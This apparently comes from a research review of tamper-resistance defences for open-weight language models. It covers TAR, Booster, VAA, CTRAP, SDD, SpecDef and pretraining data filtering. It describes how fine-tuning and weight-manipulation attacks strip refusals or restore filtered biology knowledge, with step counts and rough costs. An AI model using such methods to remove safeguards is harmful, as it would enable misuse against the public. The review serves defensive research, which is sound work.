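Part of the difficulty is that developers of safeguards choose their own attacks and measures of success. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) puts 21 open-weight models through the same tests. The models have up to eight billion parameters and come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR.

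Hossain and colleagues tested nine kinds of tampering, from fine-tuning on harmless data to deliberate attacks, and tried 40 variations of each on each model. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each attack and model, they kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, they might have counted models that agreed to everything but were too damaged to help. Qwen3-8B, for instance, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when they searched only for harmfulness.

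All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88, for the unprotected Llama, to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 0.08 of that loss to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. Some of the apparent gain in safety may come from this loss of ability, since a weaker model gives less convincing harmful answers.

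In a second experiment, the researchers themselves applied seven defences to three models of about eight billion parameters each. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, nearly destroyed the Llama models' general ability, yet the average score after attacks was still at least 0.70.

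The defences did better against a weak attacker, limited to 64 steps on mostly harmless data. With settings tuned for this attack, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, and a version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But against the full-strength attack, every model protected by these two defences still scored at least 0.82. Such a safeguard might stop an attacker who is careless or has very little money, but do almost nothing against one with slightly more to spend.

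TamperBench measures refusals, where TAR was always weaker, so it doesn't establish how well TAR suppresses knowledge. Its results do fit a wider pattern of defences performing worse when other researchers test them. Hossain and colleagues cite a finding by Casper and colleagues that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by other researchers show that the best defences resist several hundred. In a 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the figure for current techniques at "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best".

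The gap can arise without dishonesty, because a developer who tries 28 attacks and reports the average measures something different from a tester who tries 40 versions of each attack and reports the worst result. The tester's approach is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

### What a step count measures

A training step takes more computation on a larger model or with more examples. The cheaper form of fine-tuning that defeated TAR used 500 steps, the same number as attacks that failed. Two safeguards that each withstand 500 steps on different models therefore may not be equally expensive to remove.

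The step count also usually covers a single run. An attacker who needs five attempts at 1,000 steps each has to run 5,000 steps, so TAR's unpredictability past 500 steps may help the defender somewhat. But those extra steps may become unnecessary once somebody finds settings that work every time, as Qi and colleagues did.

The number of fine-tuning steps needed to remove a safeguard also depends on when testers count it as having failed. The biosecurity score can recover gradually, so a tester who stops at 45% will report fewer steps than one who waits for 65%. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, addresses this by tracking a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning and combining the results into one measure, instead of testing only before and after.

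Some attackers may not need to fine-tune the model at all. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper on tampering without training, points out that people running a model on their own machines can manipulate its prompts or internal workings at much lower cost. A safeguard could withstand any amount of fine-tuning and still fail against these attacks.

Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A step count means little without a description of the attacks, just as the rating would without the list of tools.

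Neither Tamirisa and colleagues nor their critics put a dollar figure on removing TAR. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives one for a different safeguard, the filtered training data of O'Brien and colleagues. It estimates that fine-tuning their model of about seven billion parameters for 10,000 steps costs around $200, but doesn't show the calculation. The essay separates the cost of a step from the number of steps needed, and notes that nobody knows how that number changes as models grow. If the estimate is even roughly right, a safeguard can withstand thousands of steps and still be cheap to remove.

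## Six defences under longer training

Most tests of TAR used attacks of a fixed length. But someone who has the weights can always keep training, so it matters how a model changes as an attack goes on. In an example from *TamperTest*, a model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, but a tester who checks only at the end can't tell them apart.

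In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences by training the defended models on harmful text for thousands of steps, measuring harmfulness and general ability along the way. They call their plots cost curves, although the horizontal axis shows how much harmful text the attacker has trained on rather than what the training costs.

Researchers who study image classifiers use a similar check. An attacker can fool a classifier by changing a picture slightly over many rounds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting the attack's success against the number of rounds until the curve levels off. If doubling the rounds still helps the attacker, the test was too short. According to the paper, there are few realistic cases in which an attacker could run 100 rounds but not 1,000.

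### Anchoring and self-destruction

Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen published defences by strategy. Twelve use what they call anchoring, which is meant to hold the model's safe behaviour in place so that harmful training has little effect. The other three use self-destruction, which lets harmful training change the model but is meant to make that training ruin the model's general ability too, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

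Booster, an anchoring defence from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, works during safety training. The developer simulates one step of harmful training and checks how much better the model has become at predicting harmful answers. Let w be the model's weights and w′ the weights after the simulated step. If f measures the model's error on safe answers and h its error on harmful ones, Booster minimises

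f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w′)],

where λ determines how much the second part counts. A low total means that the model gives safe answers and learns little from one harmful step.

In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue for self-destruction on the grounds that a safe model doesn't have to refuse, as long as it never gives a harmful answer. A model too damaged to follow any instruction meets that standard. They train the model to answer harmful questions with well-written but irrelevant text, such as instructions for making coffee in reply to a question about killing someone. An attacker's training then has to make these well-written answers less likely, which should damage the model's ability to write good answers to anything. They prove, for a simplified model, that harmful training can have this effect under some conditions, but not that an attacker can't avoid it.

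CTRAP is more direct. The developer simulates one step of harmful training, then trains the original weights so that taking that step would make the model answer everything with a fixed word such as "error". Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose this approach in *CTRAP* after testing two methods that try to remove harmful knowledge selectively. Both slowed an attack at first, but after 400 steps the models were about as harmful as one with no defence. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the model's general ability to learn, which selective removal leaves intact. When they tested CTRAP against entirely harmful data, they used only 100 to 500 training examples.

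The two strategies need different measures of success. *TamperTest* multiplies safety by general ability at each point in an attack, so a model that collapses gets a low score, even though CTRAP is designed to cause that collapse. Zloczower and colleagues plot safety and general ability separately.

### Four ways to represent an attacker

Developers can't know how somebody will attack a model after release, so all fifteen defences rely on a stand-in for the attack. Zloczower and colleagues find four kinds of stand-in.

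Six defences prepare the model for a disturbance of limited size. Typically, the developer disturbs the model slightly during safety training and teaches it to stay safe anyway. Vaccine disturbs the numbers the model computes internally as it reads text. Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA) disturbs the weights and gives extra training on the safety examples models forget most easily. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that models tended to forget the same examples whether users fine-tuned them on film reviews, news or mathematics.

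RepNoise scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful text into something like random noise, so an attacker has less to build on. But it can only scramble the representation the model has when it is applied, and further training can create a new one.

Booster, CTRAP, TAR and two others rehearse a short attack. Booster and CTRAP simulate a single step, while TAR simulates 64. (Another defence, KT-IPA, combines simulated attacks with scrambling.)

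SDD and a method called SEAM train a model so that improving either its harmful or its harmless behaviour should damage the other. SEAM does this by making the weight changes that improve harmful answers point in roughly the opposite direction from those that improve ordinary ones.

The released weights don't force an attacker to keep to any of these assumptions. An attacker can change the weights more than the developer's disturbance did, keep training past the point where the rehearsal ended, or gradually break the link. Zloczower and colleagues therefore expected all four kinds of protection to wear away under continued training.

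### Seventy-two attacks

The researchers applied Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and a method they label Unlearn-Smooth to four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They attacked each defended model at three strengths, which differed in how far each step could move the weights, for a total of 72 runs. For comparison, they attacked the four undefended models in the same way. Each run lasted 3,375 steps, or three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. They saved 21 checkpoints per run, spaced more closely at the start.

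At each checkpoint, the model answered 1,000 harmful questions. StrongREJECT, an automated judge that Hossain and colleagues also used in TamperBench, scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the harmful request. The model also answered 600 multiple-choice questions as a rough test of general ability.

All 72 defended models ended more harmful than at release, though the smallest rise in harmfulness was only 0.022. The average rise was 0.372 and the largest was 0.520.

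The defences did worst on Llama-3.1. In the strongest attack, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. Vaccine did somewhat better on Llama-2 at the same attack strength, but harmfulness still rose from 0.013 to 0.393. The model's general ability also rose, from 0.451 to 0.537.

These scores probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Zloczower and colleagues used one attack at three strengths, while Hossain and colleagues searched much more widely and pushed every undefended model of this size to a score above 0.85. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the questions differed. But Hossain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about two of the same defences, Booster and SDD. On both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, models with either defence had average scores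 after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's.

### Attacks that failed or damaged the model

VAA withstood all three attack strengths on Zephyr, with harmfulness never exceeding 0.069. But even before any attack, the defended model was much less capable than the original, scoring 0.425 for general ability compared with 0.664. The strongest attack reduced its score to 0.378.

As with TAR, some of the apparent safety may come from this loss of ability. The loss can hardly explain all of it, because Llama-2 with Vaccine started with a similar general ability score (0.451) and became far more harmful. VAA seems to have protected Zephyr, but it also reduced the model's general ability score by more than a third. On Llama-3.1, VAA made almost no difference to the outcome of the strongest attack.

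On Qwen3, VAA produced a third result. In the strongest attack, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. The attack weakened the model's refusals but left it of little use. Stopping near peak harmfulness might have left the attacker with a better model, although the model lost general ability as harmfulness rose at all three attack strengths. VAA is an anchoring defence, but this result is close to what the designers of self-destruction defences hope for.

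CTRAP is designed to make the model collapse under attack, but on Zephyr the collapse was mild. Under the strongest attack, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. The original Zephyr scored 0.664 on general ability, so this is a real loss for the attacker, but the model could still answer about half of the test questions.

### How much delay

In most of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at the same stage of training as in the undefended models. Some defences delayed the rise, but by the end of training Llama-3.1 was as harmful with any of the six defences as without one.

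Huang and colleagues' own tests of Booster put numbers on such a delay. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on increasing amounts of data, a tenth of it harmful, and measured the share of harmful questions that the model then answered unsafely:

| Training examples | No defence | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 63.9% | 53.6% | 20.1% |
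| 2,000 | 74.0% | 66.7% | 33.6% |
| 2,500 | 75.3% | 73.8% | 50.9% |

Booster roughly doubled the number of examples an attacker needed to do the same damage, from 1,000 to 2,000. Its advantage over the undefended model peaked at 44 percentage points with 1,500 examples and fell to 24 with 2,500, because the undefended model had levelled off while the defended one was still getting worse. Vaccine's advantage had almost disappeared by 2,500 examples.

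Booster increased safety training time from 0.54 hours to 1.86, while the fine-tuning took about six minutes. If fine-tuning time grows in proportion to the data, the developer spent almost 80 extra minutes to delay the attacker by about six. But the developer spends that time only once per model, and every attacker who starts from the released weights faces the delay.

VAA requires less computation from the developer, about 1.5 times as much as ordinary safety training, and its advantage lasted throughout Chen and colleagues' tests. After one pass through data that was again one-tenth harmful, Llama-2 with VAA answered 14.6% of harmful questions unsafely, compared with 27.7% for the undefended model. After five passes, the figures were 20.0% and 32.9%, so the gap was still about 13 points. Those attacks used 1,000 examples, far fewer than the 9,000 entirely harmful ones that overcame VAA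 on Llama-3.1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that VAA doesn't completely prevent the loss of safeguards.

### One attack on small models

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with a single random seed. Retests of TAR had produced very different scores when only the seed changed, so any individual curve, including the one for VAA on Zephyr, might look different in a second run. The broad pattern across 72 runs is much less likely to be due to chance.

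Zloczower and colleagues also rebuilt the defences, mostly from the developers' code, and the results apply to those versions. Unlearn-Smooth changed the most, because its inventors designed it to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to preserve refusals. For four of the six defences, they chose the settings partly by using the same questions that later measured general ability, which may have inflated those scores. They didn't test any defence that scrambles representations, but RepNoise, which does, finished only two points below the undefended model in Huang and colleagues' experiment with 2,500 examples.

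All of the defended models were small by current standards. Hossain and colleagues attacked two larger models without added defences and found them about as vulnerable as small ones. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same kind of attack. Size alone evidently doesn't protect a model, though a defence might still work better on a large one.

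The curves can't be used to work out how much money an attack would cost. Zloczower and colleagues report 324,000 attack steps in total, including runs on four further undefended models, but not the processor time, because their records omit part of the work. The amounts of text on the horizontal axis aren't directly comparable across models either, since models divide text differently and larger ones need more computation for each piece. The start of each curve is also a poor guide to the minimum effort, because the attack began with very small updates and an attacker in a hurry could use a shorter schedule.

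### Moving first

Many of these defences come from research on companies that fine-tune models for customers. In the papers on Booster, VAA and CTRAP, a customer uploads training data that contains harmful examples, and the company does the training. The company decides how long the training lasts, so it is reasonable to test a defence over a fixed length. With open weights, the attacker decides how long to train, after the developer has finished working on the model.

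Training the defence for longer only changes the weights from which the attacker starts. Unlike a password guess against a slow hash, a training step takes no more computation on a defended model than on an undefended one of the same design. A defence can therefore only increase the number of steps needed, and the attacker can run more.

Simulating longer attacks during training takes the developer a lot of compute. TAR's training has 750 rounds, so making each simulated attack one step longer adds 750 steps to the developer's work, while lengthening the real attack by one step adds only one step to the attacker's. The developer's disadvantage is somewhat smaller in practice, because protection can hold for more steps than were simulated, as TAR's did in some attacks. Still, the developer has to choose a length before release, and the attacker can choose a longer one afterwards.

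Anyone who tests a defence has the same problem. VAA on Zephyr withstood all 3,375 training steps, but Zloczower and colleagues could also run only a limited number of steps, so they don't know whether it would have withstood a longer attack.

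## Deep Ignorance and the cost of replacing missing knowledge

TAR and the six defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested are all meant to protect a model that already has the harmful ability. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed text about dangerous biology from the pre-training data, so that an attacker would need suitable text as well as computing time.

### A filter in two stages

The main part of the training data contained about 410 million web documents, too many to examine closely, so the filter begins with a keyword search. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick out technical terms from 15,231 research papers on subjects close to biological weapons. They dropped terms that are also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data without further checks.

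A classifier, a small language model trained to sort documents, then estimates whether each remaining document contains unwanted material. Keywords alone would remove a lot of harmless text. In tests, the keyword list caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were unwanted.

Building and applying both filtering stages took 0.83% as much computation as training a model, or 0.61% when the classifier checked only the final part of the data. These figures count arithmetic operations on graphics processors, and filtering looks more demanding in processor time. The full run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 graphics processors for about a day and a half, or about 2,880 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training one model. The keyword search runs on ordinary processors, so the H100s may have been idle for much of the run. A developer could probably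 avoid that idle time, and can use the filtered data for more than one model.

### What the filtered models didn't know

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, under a computing contract worth $476,000. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The last 50 billion came from a mixture with a larger share of scientific papers and question-and-answer material.

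One model was trained on all the data. Another was trained with a "strong" filter, which drops every document the keyword search flags, removing 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the final mixture. A third was trained with a "weak" filter, which keeps flagged documents in the final mixture if the classifier labels them harmless, and so drops only 5.0% of that mixture.

To test the models' knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from the benchmark that Tamirisa and colleagues had used for TAR. Many of these questions don't require any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 of 1,273 questions that three other language models all got right from the answer options alone. They also made a harder version that hides the options from the model and checks which answer it assigns the highest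 probability.

| Model | Multiple choice, shortcuts removed | Options hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their general ability hardly changed, whereas TAR had cost its models more than ten points on average. (The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.)

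But the unfiltered model didn't score very high either. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it reached 50% on the full set of questions, and it scored only eight or nine points higher than the filtered models on the multiple-choice version without shortcuts. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 64.6% on that version. So the experiment can't show how much knowledge the same filter would keep out of a more capable model.

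### Ten thousand steps

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied a safeguard called Circuit Breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model so that text on a forbidden subject scrambles the model's internal processing. They also tested a version that trains the model against simulated attacks on that processing. They left out TAR, which they considered resource-intensive and delicate.

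Before tampering, Circuit Breaking and filtering were about equally effective. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid Circuit Breaking but had no effect on what the filtered models knew. A law firm that fine-tuned a filtered model on its contracts would be unlikely to restore the missing biology knowledge by accident.

The deliberate attacks trained the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much training as the other safeguards did. The longest attack in the ten earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues compared ran for 3,000 steps.

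The test stopped at 10,000 steps, so it doesn't establish how many steps an attacker would need. O'Brien and colleagues present 10,000 steps as the length of attack that the models resisted, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same result as recovery of the lost performance within 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks could well do better than theirs.

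Deep Ignorance found that manipulating a filtered model's internal processing, without retraining it, was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice biology questions. The attack failed when the answer options were hidden, so the researchers suspect that it made the model better at spotting likely answers rather than at biology. Adding Circuit Breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to this attack.

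The researchers also tried training models on false biology, hoping that an attacker would have to correct errors as well as fill gaps. This didn't clearly help. On most of the tests, the false documents were more likely to raise the model's score than lower it, perhaps because they taught the model how biologists write.

### Supplying the missing information

A filtered model can still use information that a person puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit Breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

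Deep Ignorance points out that someone who can find the right passage for the model can also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is persuasive for simple facts, but less so when the person can't understand the passage, because language models are good at explaining difficult texts.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtering can prevent harmful tendencies, using a smaller model from another group, which had removed toxic and harmful text from its training data. The model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than one trained on unfiltered data, and it was easier to manipulate with examples of harmful answers in the prompt. Insulting someone or complying with a harmful request requires no rare facts, so a model can learn to do either from almost any text.

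### The price of the attack

O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, software and skill to run more, and a few thousand more take little extra compute.

Deep Ignorance reports that the attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. Maiwald and colleagues interpret this as the total for four runs and estimate that one run costs about $50, assuming $5 per processor-hour. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost $170, close to the $200 estimate in the Effective Altruism Forum essay. At either price, most people who could attempt the attack can still afford it, despite the hundredfold increase in the number of steps.

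The more promising obstacle is data, because the attacker needs text that teaches the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that obtaining good text may become the main bottleneck. As a guide to its price, they cite the WMDP benchmark, which cost over $200,000 to develop according to Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *The WMDP Benchmark*. O'Brien and colleagues infer that an attacker's data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help.

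Much of the $200,000 paid for work an attacker doesn't need, because it went towards questions that test knowledge, while an attacker needs material that teaches it. In the March 2024 version, the money paid for 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, including 1,520 on biology. If every question cost the same, the biology part came to about $73,000. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

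For biology, the textbook consisted of published research papers, including those the experts had used to write the questions. These papers already existed, and the experts contributed their knowledge of which ones mattered. Li and colleagues don't report the cost of the experts' time separately, and it may be a small part of the total.

The experiment also favored the attacker by training the models on the papers that many of the test questions were based on. A real attacker would have to guess which sources contain the information they need, and 10,000 steps on less suitable text might teach the model less.

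Real weapons knowledge may be much harder to collect than the benchmark's material, because Li and colleagues deliberately left sensitive information out. O'Brien and colleagues make this point, and add that nobody knows how the effort spent on a dataset relates to the success of fine-tuning on it. The benchmark's budget is a poor estimate of the data's true cost, which could be close to zero for a subject covered in public papers and far above $200,000 for one that depends on unpublished know-how.

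### When the data is free

Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, in which missing knowledge is relatively easy to replace. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of sentences, and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them with open weights, and some have removed viral data from the training set as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

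As intended, the filter made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance, using between $47 and $79 of computing time for the largest model. This estimate leaves out the cost of finding the data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable because most of the relevant sequences are public.

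The computation needed for recovery rose with model size, about tenfold from 150 million to 650 million parameters and another three- to sixfold from there to 3 billion. A much larger model might therefore take a lot of computation to restore. But Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the missing data.

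The protection from filtering training data depends partly on what other people publish, so it can weaken after release without anybody changing the weights. By contrast, a website owner who chooses a slow password hash knows how much work each guess will take, whatever else is on the internet.

### Recovery by another measure

Two other groups used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured recovery by how well a model predicts the text of medical papers. Filtering whole documents looks much weaker by this measure.

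In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, restoring medical capability took only 1.5 times as many tokens for a model trained with medical documents filtered out as for one that had unlearned medicine after pre-training. When the filter removed only individual medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each document, it took 13 times as many tokens as for the unlearned model. Medical facts often appear in passing in documents on other subjects, so a document filter has to either miss them or discard everything around them.

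Rathi and Radford also found that filtering improved relative to unlearning as models grew. With either safeguard, however, restoring a larger model took a smaller share of its original training computation. In most of Maiwald and colleagues' protein tests, larger models instead needed a larger share of their original training data to recover. There is still no reliable rule for predicting from experiments on small models how much computation or data it would take to restore a leading one.

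Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report an even lower figure for document filtering. Their filtered model, with about a billion parameters, caught up with an unfiltered one after only 100,000 tokens of medical text. O'Brien and colleagues' models still resisted after 305 million, about 3,000 times as many. The two studies used different models, subjects and filters, and they also measured recovery differently, *DETER* by how well the model predicted medical text and O'Brien and colleagues by how well it answered questions. A model can probably predict medical papers better as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, well before it has learned enough to answer questions about rare facts. For a developer worried about weapons, question answering seems the more relevant test.

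Glarou and Jaggi then added a second safeguard. At intervals during pre-training, they trained the model to predict some of the removed medical documents worse. The largest model then took 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, while the smallest took only three times as many. Even 2.09 million tokens is just 0.01% of the number used to pre-train the largest model.

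They also varied how hard they pushed the model away from medicine. At first, pushing harder slowed recovery and reduced general performance only a little. Beyond a certain point, it damaged general performance much more and barely slowed recovery any further. TAR's developers saw a similar pattern when they gave up more general ability for protection.

### A change that leaves behaviour intact

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026) challenged the assumption behind filtering that a model with no information about a subject must be slow to learn it.

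Information here means mutual information, the extent to which knowing one thing helps to predict another. If a model's outputs have no mutual information with the right answers, no method can extract the answers from those outputs. But this describes the model at release, and fine-tuning speed depends on how the model changes in response to training.

Their simplest example has one adjustable number, a. The input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is always x, and the model's output is a·x. Suppose the developer releases the model with a = 0. It outputs 0 every time, which reveals nothing about the answer. Its error is

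½(a − 1)²,

and a single training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, where the error is zero. The model had no information about the answer and learned it in one step.

Two sets of weights can behave identically on every input and still learn at different speeds. Both contain the same information, so any minimum number of training steps derived only from that information must be the same for both, and can't exceed the number the faster one needs. If an attacker can convert the released model into a faster-learning equivalent with little effort, the original's learning speed doesn't show how much work the attacker must do.

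Rosati and colleagues tried this on two of O'Brien and colleagues' models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. They first changed the filtered model in a way that preserved its behaviour and needed no extra data or training. Then they fine-tuned the models on most of the benchmark's biology questions for 293 updates, holding back 100 questions for testing.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions |
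|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, after the change | 69.3% | 54.0% |

On the questions used for training, the change removed the whole measured advantage of filtering. A change of the same kind also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly, so that it needed 225 updates instead of 125 to reach 60% on the training questions. The original filtered model needed 150. An evaluator who saw only these speeds might have concluded that the unfiltered model was the one missing the knowledge.

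In a separate test, Rosati and colleagues suppressed a small model's ability to sort certain news articles. Relearning the task took 280 updates, but only 25 after a change to the model that preserved its behaviour. This comparison is based on a single run.

The paper suggests, based on its biology results, that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect". Elsewhere, it more cautiously presents the result as a limit on what removing information can guarantee, rather than on how useful it is. The evidence supports the more cautious claim much better.

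On the held-back questions, the change reduced the filtered model's disadvantage from 14.7 points to 6.0. These scores are imprecise, since they average three runs on the same 100 questions and the standard deviation between runs was as high as five points. Accuracy on training questions partly reflects memorisation, which is weak evidence of whether a model understands the subject.

Rosati and colleagues also drew on all 1,273 questions, including the 405 that other models could answer without seeing the question. Training on such questions may teach a model to recognise patterns in the benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues had checked whether their filtered models were merely unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests. Practice on other subjects raised the biology score by only about two points, but it didn't include the benchmark's own questions.

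The difference in speed was also small. With the change, the filtered model reached 60% on the training questions after 125 updates instead of 150. Rosati and colleagues measured accuracy every 25 updates, so the two results are one measurement apart. They didn't try to speed up the unfiltered model, so they didn't compare the fastest version of each.

Most importantly, Rosati and colleagues' test ran for only 293 updates, about 3% of the length of the original attack, and used different material. O'Brien and colleagues' claim concerns thousands of updates on scientific papers. The change might save an attacker most of those updates or very few, and the test was too short to show which. Rosati and colleagues' mathematical account of how the change affects learning also covers only the simplest form of training, and they note that other forms need their own analysis.

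The theoretical point still holds despite these objections. O'Brien and colleagues inferred resistance from attacks they ran on the weights as released, and the challenge gives a concrete reason why a different starting point could make those attacks faster. O'Brien and Casper had treated training data curation as an open problem two months earlier, in the review by Casper and colleagues. Frank Rudzicz co-authored both that review and the challenge.

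A faster starting point doesn't supply missing facts. In Rosati and colleagues' test, the attacker had over a thousand expert-written questions with the correct answers, the part of the benchmark that cost so much to produce. If filtering makes an attack expensive, the expense probably comes from obtaining the material, and their change doesn't reduce it.

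## Can a slowdown be guaranteed?

Each guess against a slow password hash takes a fixed amount of computation, because a thief who skips part of the calculation gets the wrong answer. The step counts for TAR and for filtered training data come from particular attacks, but a guarantee would require a minimum that holds for every attack.

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues changed a filtered model's weights so that it behaved the same but learned faster. A developer can use similar changes to make a model learn more slowly. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) had already described a defence based on this idea and worked out how much effort an informed attacker would need to undo it.

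### Why sharp curves mean small steps

Training measures a model's error, called the loss, and then moves the weights slightly in a direction that reduces it. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights. The slope shows which way is down, but not how soon the ground will rise again. A long step that is safe in a gently curved valley lands higher up the opposite side of a sharply curved one, and further steps carry the model away from the bottom. If L is the sharpest curvature, a safe step size is about 1/L.

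Suppose a model has just two weights, x and y, and its loss is

½(x² + L·y²),

which is lowest when both are zero. A step of size 1/L removes all of the error in y, but only a fraction 1/L of the error in x. Reducing x to a hundredth of its starting value takes 7 steps if L is 2, 459 if L is 100, and 46,050 if L is 10,000. The landscape is the same in the x direction each time, but the steep y direction limits the size of every step.

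Rosati and colleagues start from a general result of this kind for gradient descent, the simplest training method. Let D be the distance from the released weights to the ones the attacker is looking for, and suppose the attacker stops once the slope is no steeper than ε. Then it is enough to take

k = (L·D)² / ε²

steps. Doubling the curvature quadruples this number. For a faster method on a bowl-shaped landscape, the corresponding number grows only with the square root of L, so doubling the curvature adds about 41%.

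Both formulas give a number of steps that is sufficient. A defender would need proof that fewer steps would not be enough, which neither formula provides. Rosati and colleagues make the same distinction in their October paper, where they say that a real certificate would have to limit an attacker's progress throughout any permitted attack. The number of steps also depends on the training method. A method that chose a separate step size for each weight could solve the two-weight example immediately, however large L was.

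### SpecDef

Measuring curvature directly in a model with billions of weights takes a lot of computation. Rosati and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the curvature has a lower bound that depends on how strongly individual layers amplify their input. A developer can therefore raise the curvature by enlarging some of the weights. Rosati and colleagues' defence, SpecDef, enlarges weights in a few layers and compensates elsewhere so the model's answers stay the same.

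The developer runs SpecDef only once, before release. This took under 15 seconds on ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. Scores on general tests changed by no more than one percentage point, even when SpecDef multiplied the chosen quantities by a billion.

To test it, the researchers trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned dangerous biology to recover the knowledge. Without SpecDef, the model's score on the biology benchmark rose from 20% to above 60% within 26 to 120 steps, depending on the attacker's settings. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run ruined the model, usually in about ten steps, and the score stayed near 20%. The researchers counted a model as ruined once a standard measure of its error in predicting ordinary text had doubled.

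SpecDef doesn't slow training by a known factor. Any training step small enough not to overshoot is too small to change the weights at the computer's limited numerical precision. If the attacker can't get around this, it protects the model better than a slowdown would. But the multiplier has to be high enough. A low one can help the attacker, whereas raising a website's bcrypt setting never makes passwords easier to guess. In one set of tests, undefended gpt-oss-20b took 580 steps to reach the attacker's target. With a multiplier of 1,000, it took an average of 16, though at least one of the three runs also ruined the model. With 10,000, every run failed. Rosati and colleagues expected something like this, since a steeper slope also produces larger updates, and they intend SpecDef only for high multipliers.

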